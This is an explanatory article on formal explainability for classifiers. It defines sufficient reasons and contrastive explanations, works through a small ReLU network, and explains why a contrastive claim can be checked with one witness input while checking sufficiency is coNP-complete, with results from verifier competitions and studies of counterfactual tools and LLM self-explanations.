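# Contrastive explanations, sufficient reasons and the cost of checking them

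## What the two kinds of explanation say

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a finite number of classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "decline" or images into digits. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain to people why a classifier put a particular input in a particular class. Its most popular tools, including LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each part of the input mattered, with no guarantee that the estimate is right. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, mentions an explanation that fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one. Formal explainability is a smaller branch of the field, dating from about 2018, in which an explanation is a precise logical statement about the classifier, and in principle someone can check whether the statement is true.

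Most of the work in this branch concerns two kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values determine the output, whatever the rest of the input contains. A contrastive explanation is a set of features such that changing only those features can change the output. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that lets a machine reject papers. The message "anything over ten pages in a font below 11 points gets rejected, regardless of content" gives an author a sufficient reason, while "a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough" gives a contrastive explanation.

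The contrastive explanation takes much less work to confirm than the sufficient reason. One revised paper that the machine accepts is enough to prove it. The sufficient reason covers every long paper in small type that anyone could submit, so a sceptic has to rule out an exception among all of them. This difference matters more when someone offers an explanation as evidence that a system is safe than when an author is only curious, because the reassuring claim is usually the one about all cases.

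### Classifiers, instances and completions

A classifier has n features, numbered 1 to n, and each feature has its own set of allowed values, such as 0 and 1 for a yes/no test, a short list for a blood type, or a range of numbers for an age. An input gives every feature one allowed value, and the classifier is a function f that assigns a class to every input. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) treats Bayesian networks, decision trees, random forests and some neural networks alike, as functions to be explained, even though their internal structures differ.

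The instance v is the input whose class someone wants explained. A completion of a set S of features is an input that has v's values on S and any allowed values on the other features. With n binary features, a set of k features has 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ completions, so each feature left out of the set doubles the number.

A very small neural network is enough to see everything in this section at work. It has three 0/1 inputs and computes

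y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ − 0.5,

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The class is 1 if y ≥ 0, and 0 if not. All eight inputs fit in a table:

| x₁x₂x₃ | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| class | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU term is above zero only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, so the network computes "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃". The instance to explain is (1,1,1), which is in class 1.

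### The definitions

A set S is a sufficient reason for the class of v if every completion has that class:

∀x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

The word "every" is literal and includes inputs that nobody would ever encounter. Darwiche gives the example of a convolutional network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1 in images of 16 by 16 pixels. One sufficient reason for classifying a certain image as a 0 consists of three white pixels out of 256. The network therefore classifies any image with those three pixels white as a 0, even if it looks like no digit at all. A method that sampled only realistic digits might never reveal this weakness.

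A set Y is a contrastive explanation if some input that differs from v only inside Y has another class:

∃x: xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v).

An input x of this kind is a witness. In the small network, {1,3} is contrastive at (1,1,1), with (0,1,0) as its witness.

This definition requires only that some change to the features in Y alter the class; other changes to them may not. In Darwiche's example, a decision tree diagnoses a disease in Lara, a patient who is diabetic and overweight and has blood type A. Weight and blood type together form a contrastive explanation. There are two other weights and three other blood types, so both can be changed in six ways, and working through the tree shows that only three of them reverse the diagnosis. Making Lara underweight with type O reverses it, for example, but making her underweight with type AB does not. This problem does not arise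 when the features are 0/1 and no feature can be dropped from the contrastive set. A change that alters the class must then change every feature in the set, since otherwise a smaller set would have been enough, and each feature has only one other value.

The definition also accepts a change to any other class. Suppose a lender's classifier has three outcomes, a large loan, a small loan and a refusal, and an applicant who got the small loan asks why they didn't get the large one. An altered application that ends in refusal is a valid witness, but it doesn't answer the applicant's question. Darwiche's remedy is to merge "small loan" and "refusal" into a single class before asking, so the only way to leave that class is to get the large loan.

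### How the definitions fit together

Suppose S is not a sufficient reason. Then some completion of S has a class other than f(v). That completion agrees with v on S, so it differs from v only on features outside S, which makes it a witness that the features outside S are contrastive. The argument runs backwards just as well. Hence:

S is a sufficient reason exactly when the set of features outside S is not contrastive.

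This derivation holds for any f, however f is computed. It only negates a "for all" to get a "there is", but almost everything else about the two kinds of explanation depends on it. Establishing a sufficient reason means showing that no witness exists among the remaining features.

Both properties are also monotone, meaning that if a set has the property, so does every set that contains it. If S is sufficient and T contains S, then every completion of T is also a completion of S and so has the right class. If Y is contrastive and Z contains Y, the witness for Y is also a witness for Z. The set of all features is always sufficient, since its only completion is v itself, and the empty set is never contrastive.

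Large sets are therefore easy to find but uninformative, so small ones are of more interest. "Small" has two senses here. A set with the property is minimal if dropping any feature loses the property, and minimum if no other set with the property has fewer features. Monotonicity makes minimality much easier to test. A set of 20 features has over a million proper subsets, but each of them lies inside one of the 20 sets obtained by dropping a single feature. If none of those 20 has the property, no smaller subset can have it either, so 20 tests are enough. This shortcut does not work for minimum sets, because a set with fewer features and the same property need not be a subset of the one being tested.

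The small network has only eight sets of features, so one can list them all at the instance (1,1,1):

| S | Completions in class 0 | S sufficient? | Features outside S | Contrastive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 000, 010, 100 | no | {1,2,3} | yes |
| {1} | 100 | no | {2,3} | yes |
| {2} | 010 | no | {1,3} | yes |
| {3} | none | yes | {1,2} | no |
| {1,2} | none | yes | {3} | no |
| {1,3} | none | yes | {2} | no |
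| {2,3} | none | yes | {1} | no |
| {1,2,3} | none | yes | ∅ | no |

The minimal sufficient reasons are {3} and {1,2}. The set {3} is sufficient because the ReLU term is never negative, so the output is at least 0.5 when x₃ = 1. It is minimal because dropping feature 3 allows (0,0,0), which changes the prediction. The set {1,2} is sufficient because the ReLU term equals 1 when both inputs are 1, so y is 0.5 or 1.5. It is minimal because dropping feature 1 allows (0,1,0) and dropping feature 2 allows (1,0,0), both of which change the prediction. Only {3} is minimum, because it has fewer features.

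The minimal contrastive explanations are {1,3}, with witness (0,1,0), and {2,3}, with witness (1,0,0). Both witnesses lower y to −0.5. Flipping any single input of (1,1,1) leaves the class at 1, so neither set can lose a feature. Both sets have two features, so both are also minimum.

The features that a minimal sufficient reason leaves out need not form a minimal contrastive explanation. In the table, {1,2} leaves out {3}, which is not contrastive. The two kinds of minimal set are instead related by hitting-set duality, under which each minimal set of one kind shares a feature with every minimal set of the other kind.

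The explanations above are for one instance. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same Boolean function but explains the input (1,0,0), which is in class 0. For that input, the only minimal sufficient reason is {2,3}, and the minimal contrastive explanations are {2} and {3}. Feature 1 no longer appears in any of them.

### Changes within a radius

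People often don't need an explanation that covers every allowed value of the free features. An engineer, for example, may care only whether slight noise in an image can change its classification. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) adds a distance limit to both definitions. Given a distance measure and a radius ε, S is sufficient within ε if every completion at distance at most ε from v has the class of v, and Y is contrastive within ε if it has a witness at distance at most ε from v. The distance can be the number of features that differ (the Hamming distance), the sum of the changes, the largest single change, or another standard norm. With the Hamming distance, a radius of n excludes nothing, so the definitions are the same as the original ones.

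Their example has three real-valued features. The class is 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and the instance is (1,1,1). Without a limit on distance, only the full set of three features is sufficient, because any one feature can move far enough to break a condition. If the changes can sum to at most 1, feature 1 alone is sufficient, because with x₁ held at 1, x₂ + x₃ can reach at most 3, which is still below 4. The explanation shrinks from three features to one, but its guarantee holds only within that distance.

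The restricted definitions connect explanation with robustness, a much larger research area. An adversarial example is an input within ε of v that has a different class, so the features on which it differs from v form a contrastive set within ε. If there is no adversarial example, the classifier is robust at v, and the empty set is a sufficient reason within ε. The small network is robust at (1,1,1) for Hamming radius 1, because no single flip changes its class. At radius 2, the inputs (0,1,0) and (1,0,0) come into range, and the minimal sets are the same as without a distance limit.

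The complement relation and monotonicity still hold, since the radius excludes the same inputs for both kinds of explanation. As the radius ε grows, contrastive sets stay contrastive, while sufficient reasons may fail. Minimal sets, however, may not stay minimal. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a classifier with two features that assigns (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0) a different class from the input (1, 1). If each feature may change by at most 0.5, both must change to reach a different class. If each may change by 1, changing either feature alone is enough, so the two-feature set is no longer minimal.

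### Where the notions and their names came from

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, asked which features, once fixed, would let all the others vary freely without changing the decision. They called a minimal set of this kind a PI-explanation, after the prime implicants of logic, which are conjunctions that guarantee a formula's truth but would no longer do so if any part were removed. Their method first compiled the classifier into a decision diagram. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, reached the same notion from abduction, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation, which gave rise to the name "abductive explanation", or AXp. They encoded neural networks as constraints and used a general-purpose solver to reason about them. Darwiche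 and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, used the term "sufficient reason", crediting an earlier use to Lindner and Möllney. They reserved it for minimal sets, but Barceló and colleagues dropped that condition, which is convenient because sufficiency and minimality are separate claims and need separate evidence.

Philosophers and psychologists studied contrastive explanations before they were defined formally. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed work from the social sciences and concluded that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, which he calls the foil. In his example, a user wants to know why a program labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, and the useful answer is that the animal has eight legs and not six. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, cited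 Miller when they gave the formal definition, whose minimal sets are abbreviated CXp. The formal definition captures less than Miller's account, because its foil is any other class and it has no way to select the difference a person would find relevant. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, use "contrastive explanation" in a wider sense closer to Miller's, for a pair of matched answers to "why this?" and "why not that?".

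Other authors call minimal contrastive sets "counterfactual explanations" or "necessary reasons", but the second term has two meanings. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, use it for contrastive explanations because the decision is no longer guaranteed once all the listed values change. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) say a decision has a necessary reason only if it has exactly one minimal sufficient reason. The small network's decision at (1,1,1) has two necessary reasons by the 2022 definition and none by the 2020 one.

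### NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ

Complexity theory describes how hard it is to check an explanation. It classifies yes/no problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A procedure is "quick" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

A problem is in NP if every yes-answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. One example is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Finding such an assignment may take very long, but anyone who is given one can check it quickly by evaluating the formula. A problem is in coNP if every no-answer has a short certificate of this kind. Deciding whether every assignment makes the formula true is in coNP, because a single assignment that makes it false proves that the answer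 is no. There is no obvious short certificate for a yes-answer to this question.

Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that ask whether there is a choice for which a quick test succeeds in every case. For example, a chess player might ask whether there is a move that leaves a sound position whatever the opponent replies. Even if someone tells the player the right move, the replies still need checking. Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP, and complexity theorists strongly believe, but have not proved, that it is larger than either.

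Running a network on one input takes polynomial time, so the quantifiers in each definition are enough to place the questions about explanations in complexity classes. Checking whether Y is contrastive is in NP because the definition begins with "there is an input", and that input serves as the certificate. Checking whether S is sufficient is in coNP because the definition begins with "for all inputs". Deciding whether there is a sufficient reason with at most k features adds a "there is" before the "for all", which places the question in Σ₂ᵖ. Deciding whether there is a contrastive explanation with at most k features remains in NP, because the "there is" for the set and the "there is" for the input combine into one. Barceló and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, none of these classifications can be improved under the standard assumptions.

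These classes describe worst cases. Marques-Silva objects to treating NP-hard problems as hopeless, and points out that modern solvers for logical formulas routinely handle millions of variables. But a solver's speed on typical cases doesn't determine whether its answer comes with something short that another party can check.

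## Why one input is enough to check a contrastive explanation

Suppose one person, the claimant, asserts that a set Y of features is contrastive for an instance v, and another, the checker, doubts it. Both can run the classifier. The claimant hands over Y together with a witness x, and the checker takes three steps:

1. Compare x with v feature by feature, and reject x if they differ anywhere outside Y.
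2. Confirm that every value in x is one that its feature allows.
3. Run the classifier on x, and accept the claim if the class differs from the class of v.

In the small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ − 0.5, we can check the claim that {1,3} is contrastive at (1,1,1) using the witness (0,1,0). Feature 2 equals 1 in both inputs, and all the values are 0 or 1. At the witness, ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, so y = −0.5 and the class is 0. The instance (1,1,1) is in class 1, so the claim is true. Running the network on the witness took four additions and subtractions and two comparisons.

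The checker doesn't need to know how the claimant found the witness. The check is just as good if the witness came from a lucky guess or a buggy program.

If the claimant had offered {1,2,3} with the same witness, the checker could have reduced the set to {1,3}, the features on which the witness differs from v. But the witness isn't enough to prove that {1,3} is minimal, because the proof must rule out every possible witness for {1} and for {3}.

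In a larger network, the third step takes nearly all the computation. A fully connected network needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight, plus one comparison per ReLU neuron. Barceló and colleagues measure a network's size by the digits needed to write out its weights and biases, and the number of steps is polynomial in that size even when the checker uses exact fractions. The fractions stay manageable in deep networks because the values in a layer share a common denominator with no more digits than all the earlier denominators have in total. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of possible inputs. One network in the experiments described below has 60 input features and 1,121 parameters, so a check takes roughly 1,100 multiplications, even though 60 features with only two values each would allow about 10¹⁸ inputs.

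### Real-valued inputs

The checker also has to read the witness, so the witness must be short. With 0/1 features it has n digits, but with real-valued features it may be impossible to write down. If the features of the small network can take any value from 0 to 1, then (√2/10, 1, 0) is a witness for {1,3}, since y is about −0.36, but √2/10 has infinitely many digits. A nearby fraction would also work here, but if y were only barely below zero, the fraction might need a great many digits.

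A well-known proof by Katz and colleagues placed the verification of ReLU networks in NP by guessing an input and running the network on it, but it did not show that a short input always exists. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) pointed out this gap and supplied the missing argument.

Any witness, however long, determines which ReLU neurons are active (passing their input on unchanged) and which are inactive (outputting 0). Among all inputs with the same pattern, the network is a linear function. The pattern can be written as a list of linear inequalities, one or two per neuron. The other requirements are also linear: features outside Y keep their values from v, features in Y stay in range, and the output falls on the other side of the boundary. Finding an input that meets all of them is therefore a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear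 constraints. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length. With bounded features, such a solution lies at a corner of the permitted region, where enough constraints hold with equality to fix every coordinate. The coordinates then solve a system of linear equations built from the network's weights.

In the small network with x₂ held at 1, the ReLU neuron receives x₁. Since x₁ is never negative, the neuron outputs it unchanged, and y = x₁ + x₃ − 0.5. Over the allowed values, y is smallest at (0,1,0), the same witness as before.

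The result holds for any piecewise linear activation function. It also shows that the hard part of finding a witness is finding the right pattern. Solving the linear program for a known pattern takes polynomial time, but k neurons have up to 2ᵏ patterns.

### When the witness is missing or wrong

If the claimant gives only the feature set Y, the checker has to search for a witness among 2ᵏ combinations of values, where k is the number of features in Y, all binary. A bad witness doesn't prove that the set isn't contrastive. If the claimant had offered (0,1,1) for {1,3}, the third step would have returned class 1 and the checker would have rejected the witness, even though {1,3} is contrastive.

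The same situation arises with verifiers, programs that either find an input violating a stated property of a network or prove that none exists. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) observe that anyone can confirm a reported violation by evaluating the network, but a report of no violation typically includes nothing that can be checked. The annual competition for verifiers has a rule based on this difference. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that when two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has the burden of proof, and its answer counts as correct if and only if it produces a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Agate, an early-stage tool, had 955 answers that were incorrect or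 lacked a counterexample, and the organisers credited it with no violations.

### Witnesses too close to the boundary

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes how rounding makes a computer's result depend on the order of operations. In the real-valued version of the small network, the input (0.4, 1, 0.1) gives y = 0 in exact arithmetic. This is class 1 because the rule is y ≥ 0, so the input is not a witness for {1,3}. But a program that uses ordinary 64-bit numbers and works from left to right first adds 0.4 and 1, loses a little precision, and ends with y at about −10⁻¹⁶, which is class 0. A program that first combines the 1 and the −1 gets exactly 0 and class 1. The input therefore passes the check as a witness in the first program but not in the second. It would also pass under exact arithmetic if the claimant's software put ties in class 0, so the two sides have to agree on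 the tie rule too.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found counterexamples whose outputs changed when they replayed them on different hardware, and they scored the tools a second time with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The 2026 organisers tightened the rule because, with a tolerance, one tool could prove the original property while another found a violation of the loosened one, and both would be right. Submitted inputs now have to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run them in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the specification by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample can't be used against a tool that proved the opposite. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline results reproducible, but that their validity can still depend on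 the implementation.

A more direct approach is to rerun the witness on the software that matters. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this with counterexamples from earlier competitions, testing each one on a C translation of the network. Properties that verifiers had reported as true had no counterexample to rerun, so the paper uses those verdicts without checking them.

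Borderline witnesses are common because solvers tend to stop at corners of the permitted region, where some constraint only just holds. In their 2026 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues required the new class to outscore the old one by at least 10⁻⁴, and 35.1% of the solver's witnesses for ReLU networks did so by about that amount. An extra optimisation step, which took 4 milliseconds per instance on average, can move a witness further from the boundary without changing any additional features.

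### Witnesses that nobody could encounter

The second step of the check tests each value against a list or range, so the result is only as sensible as that list or range. The same experiments treat every column of data as a number. The "zoo" dataset describes animals by mostly yes/no traits, such as feathers, but the encoding for the neural networks allows a witness with a value of 0.4 for feathers. Values that are fine separately can also be absurd together, as with a loan applicant who is 20 years old and has been employed for 25 years. Such a witness proves that the classifier changes class at that point, but it gives the applicant nothing to act on, and an engineer may reasonably not care about it. Adding the extra conditions to the definition of an allowed input before anyone makes a claim fixes this. The check stays fast as long as a program can test the conditions quickly.

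### Claims about every input

A single witness concerns a single instance. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a global contrastive reason as a set Y such that, for every input, changing only features in Y can alter the class:

∀x ∃z: zᵢ = xᵢ for every i not in Y, and f(z) ≠ f(x).

Here every x needs a witness z. In the small network with 0/1 features, {1,3} meets this condition. Some inputs can share witnesses, so four are enough for all eight inputs: (0,0,0) and (0,0,1) cover the inputs with x₂ = 0, and (0,1,0) and (0,1,1) cover those with x₂ = 1. In general, a list of witnesses needs two inputs, one from each of two classes, for every setting of the features outside Y. With 30 binary features outside Y, that is about two billion inputs.

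A rule for producing witnesses can be much shorter than a list. For {1,3}, the rule is to set x₁ to 0 and x₃ to the opposite of the current class. This works for every input because the network's class equals x₃ whenever x₁ = 0, but the checker now needs a proof of the rule. Refuting a global claim is no easier, since it takes an input whose class stays the same however the features in Y are changed. For example, {3} fails at (1,1,0) because x₁ = x₂ = 1 is sufficient for class 1. A claimant who only needs to cover the rows of a fixed dataset can supply one witness per row instead.

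### How often counterfactual tools pass

Several popular explanation tools return an altered input that is supposed to have a different class. This input is a candidate witness, so the check applies to it directly. Ignatiev and colleagues tested three of these tools on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets. DiCE tries random changes and then trims them. Growing Spheres samples points at increasing distances from the instance. The Wachter method uses numerical optimisation to balance closeness to the instance against the probability of the desired class. The classifiers were tree ensembles, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, and ReLU networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. A point passed if its values lay within the feature ranges and the classifier, run again, gave it a suitable class.

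| Tool | Passed, tree ensembles | Passed, ReLU networks | Mean features changed, trees / ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 3,754 (99.97%) | 3,755 (100%) | 2.3 / 2.1 |
| Growing Spheres | 3,755 (100%) | 3,692 (98.3%) | 3.5 / 9.8 |
| Wachter | 3,461 (92.2%) | 3,357 (89.4%) | 20.6 / 20.1 |

The Wachter method's pass rate varied widely across datasets, which its averages don't show. For tree ensembles, it passed every time on 15 of the 21 datasets. On the threeOf9 dataset, it passed for only 9 of 200 instances with trees and 10 of 200 with ReLU networks, even though changing one feature was enough to produce a witness for every instance. Growing Spheres' failures were also concentrated, with 51 of the 63 on a single dataset. A user therefore can't rely on a tool's average pass rate, but can detect each failure immediately by rerunning the classifier.

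A point can pass the check and still be a poor explanation. The Wachter points that passed changed about 20 features on average, while exact solvers found contrastive sets averaging about two features.

Language models can also propose counterfactuals for their own decisions, but they do worse when asked for small changes. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make predictions, for instance whether a person of a given age and education earned over $50,000, and then to alter the input so that the prediction would flip. On average, 97.14% of the altered inputs flipped the prediction, but only 36.30% did when the models were asked for the smallest change that would work. Many of the successful changes of unrestricted size were uninformative. For example, when asked to alter a house so that its predicted price would exceed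 $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time.

The checker has to start a new conversation for each test. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that leaving the original prediction in the conversation strongly affects the model's second answer, so a checker who does this is no longer testing the same function.

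Newer models may do better, but the evidence is mixed. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models on film reviews and sentence pairs, and found that pass rates were 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The tasks may account for the difference. Replacing one emotive word can flip the verdict on a film review, whereas making a minimal change to a table of numbers requires the model to identify its own threshold.

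## Why a sufficient reason has no known short proof

A claim of sufficiency that leaves k binary features free covers 2ᵏ completions, and one completion in another class refutes it. Darwiche's three white pixels leave 253 pixels free, so the claim that they determine the class covers about 10⁷⁶ images. Testing a billion of these images without finding an exception would leave almost all of them untested.

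If the checker can only run the classifier and can't look inside it, it must test all 2ᵏ completions to confirm that S is sufficient. If it skips even one, two classifiers can agree on every input it tested and differ on the one it skipped, so that S is sufficient for one classifier and not for the other. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) notes that this check takes exponential time and offers a weaker definition, which only requires the rows of a fixed dataset to keep their class. Checking that takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features, but the guarantee covers only the inputs in the dataset.

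A checker who can see the weights may do much better. In the small network, {3} is sufficient at (1,1,1) because the ReLU term is never negative. This proof takes one line, and would still take one line if a thousand features fed into the ReLU neuron. The question is whether every true claim of sufficiency has a proof that is short compared with the network.

### Turning a formula into a network

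Barceló and colleagues proved that checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, meaning that the problem is in coNP and every other problem in coNP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Membership in coNP is easy to prove, because one completion that the network puts in another class is a short certificate for the answer "no".

For the other half, they start from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. This problem is a standard coNP-complete one. They then build a network that computes the formula, replacing each logical operation with ReLU neurons:

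- "not a" becomes ReLU(1 − a).
- "a₁ and … and aₘ" becomes ReLU(a₁ + … + aₘ − (m − 1)).
- "a or b" means the same as "not (not a and not b)", so it becomes ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)).

Each of these pieces outputs 0 or 1 when its inputs are 0 or 1. The network's last step computes 2z − 1, where z is the value of the whole formula. The result is 1 for true and −1 for false, so class 1 means "true". Where a value has to skip a layer, an extra neuron passes it along unchanged. The network's size is polynomial in the length of the formula.

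The last step is to leave every input free. Any instance will do, such as all zeros. If the formula is false on that instance, it is not a tautology. If it is true, the instance is in class 1, and the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when every other instance is also in class 1, that is, when the formula is a tautology.

The formula "(x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁)" is true at (0,0), so the network puts this instance in class 1. The formula is false only at (1,0), which the network puts in class 0, so the empty set is not a sufficient reason. Adding "or (not x₂)" makes the formula a tautology, so the empty set is a sufficient reason in the new network.

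The proof also covers non-empty sets, because adding features with zero weight and fixing them gives equally hard cases for sets of any size. The difficulty comes from the free features, so if only ten binary features are free, 1,024 runs are enough to check the set. Checking is also hard for shallow networks, because the hardness proof works with a small, fixed number of layers.

### What short certificates would imply

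Suppose every true claim of sufficiency about a ReLU network had a short certificate that a single program could check quickly. The network built from a tautology, together with the certificate that the empty set is sufficient, would then be a short proof of that tautology. Since every problem in coNP translates into the tautology problem, every problem in coNP would also be in NP. Swapping the answers "yes" and "no" shows that every problem in NP would also be in coNP, so the two classes would be equal.

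Complexity theorists widely believe that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, then whatever the proof format, some true claims that a reason is sufficient for some network's output have no short certificate. This is a worst-case result, so a particular claim about a particular network may still be as easy to prove as the claim about {3}, which has a one-line proof. Verifiers can produce proofs for many practical networks, although Isac and colleagues note that the search behind such a proof can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU neurons.

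Whether NP equals coNP is closely related to the better-known question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes/no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. If P equalled NP, a checker could settle every claim of sufficiency quickly without a certificate from the claimant. If P and NP differed but NP equalled coNP, short certificates would exist, but finding them might take very long. A proof that NP differs from coNP would also prove that P differs from NP, because swapping the "yes" and "no" answers to a problem in P gives another problem in P.

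P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, so nobody had proved that NP differs from coNP either. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved, on the same day, that VP differs from VNP, as 张 reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). VP versus VNP is the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP and concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Varun Kanade, a researcher at Oxford, commented that P versus NP would still need new mathematical methods. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of unpublished results, but mentioned a solution to P versus NP only as a possibility.

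### How the cost depends on the model

Barceló and colleagues compared ReLU networks, which they call multilayer perceptrons, with two simpler kinds of model, decision diagrams and perceptrons. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes/no tests on single features. In the kind they study, no path tests the same feature twice. Decision trees are a special case. A perceptron adds up weighted features and a constant, and puts the input in class 1 if the total is not negative. All features are binary.

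| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change: can changing at most k features change the class? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Check sufficiency: is S a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason: is there one with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
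| Count completions: how many completions of S are in class 1? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For multilayer perceptrons, the minimum-change question is in NP because the altered input is a certificate. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, Barceló and colleagues use the graph problem vertex cover. Suppose a museum wants to place at most k guards at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a guard at at least one end. Each junction has a feature that is 1 if a guard stands there and 0 otherwise. Each corridor between junctions u and v gives the condition "xᵤ or xᵥ", and the network outputs class 1 if all these conditions hold and class 0 otherwise. The instance with no guards is in class 0. Changing at most k features can move it to class 1 exactly when k guards are enough.

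The minimum sufficient reason problem is in Σ₂ᵖ because a proposed set of k features still needs checking against all its completions. Proving that the problem is as hard as everything else in Σ₂ᵖ takes more care. The proof starts from a problem about formulas made of conditions joined by "or", where each condition is a list of requirements joined by "and". One condition is the core, and the question is whether at most k of its requirements are enough to make the whole formula true. The small network computes such a formula, "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃". With "x₁ and x₂" as the core and k = 1, the answer is no, because neither x₁ = 1 nor x₂ = 1 is enough alone. But at (1,1,1) the network has a one-feature sufficient reason, {3}, which lies outside the core, so a direct translation would give the wrong answer.

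Barceló and colleagues solve this by making k + 1 copies of every variable outside the core and requiring the formula to hold for each copy. In the example, the new formula is "((x₁ and x₂) or x₃) and ((x₁ and x₂) or x₃′)". Fixing x₃ no longer guarantees class 1, because x₃′ is free. In general, a set of k features contains no variable from at least one of the k + 1 copies, so fixing features outside the core can't help guarantee class 1.

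Counting the completions in class 1 is at least as hard as checking sufficiency, since S is sufficient for class 1 exactly when that count equals the total number of completions. The class #P contains the problems of counting the certificates of an NP problem, and complexity theorists believe it is harder than Σ₂ᵖ. If a network is built from a formula and every input is free, counting the inputs in class 1 means counting the assignments that make the formula true, which is the standard #P-complete problem. The count also gives the probability of class 1 when the free features take random values. Sampling can estimate this probability but not determine it exactly.

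These results are for binary features, but finding a minimum sufficient reason is no easier with real-valued ones. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, proved that the problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks when the free features vary continuously within a radius. They also proved that, with n features, getting within a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) of the smallest size is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for every positive ε. If a set has to preserve the prediction for only one chosen completion instead of every completion, such as the one with every free feature set to a baseline value, checking the set takes a single run of the network, but finding the smallest set is still NP-complete.

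### Why perceptrons are easy to check

In a perceptron, each feature adds its own amount to the total, whatever the other features are. The checker can therefore set each free feature to its worst value separately, and one run on the resulting input is enough to check all the completions.

Consider the perceptron

y = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃ + x₄ − 2

and the instance (1,1,0,1), where y = 4 and the class is 1. To check {1,2}, set x₃ to 1 and x₄ to 0, the values that lower y most. The result is y = 3 + 2 − 2 + 0 − 2 = 1, which is still class 1, so {1,2} is sufficient. To check {1}, set x₂ to 0 as well. Now y = −1, so {1} is not sufficient, and the input (1,0,1,0) is a witness that the other three features are contrastive.

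The same arithmetic gives the minimum sets. Changing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 lowers y by 3, 2, 2 and 1 respectively, and the class stays the same if y falls by at most 4. A set of fixed features is therefore sufficient if the possible reductions from the free features add up to at most 4. Fixing the features with the largest reductions first gives the smallest sufficient reason. With feature 1 fixed, the others can still lower y by 5, which is too much, but with features 1 and 2 fixed, the others can lower it by only 3. The smallest sufficient reason therefore has two features. To find the minimum change, the checker changes the features with the largest reductions first. Changing feature 1 lowers y by 3, which is not enough to change the class, but changing features 1 and 2 lowers it by 5, which is enough, so the minimum change also has two features.

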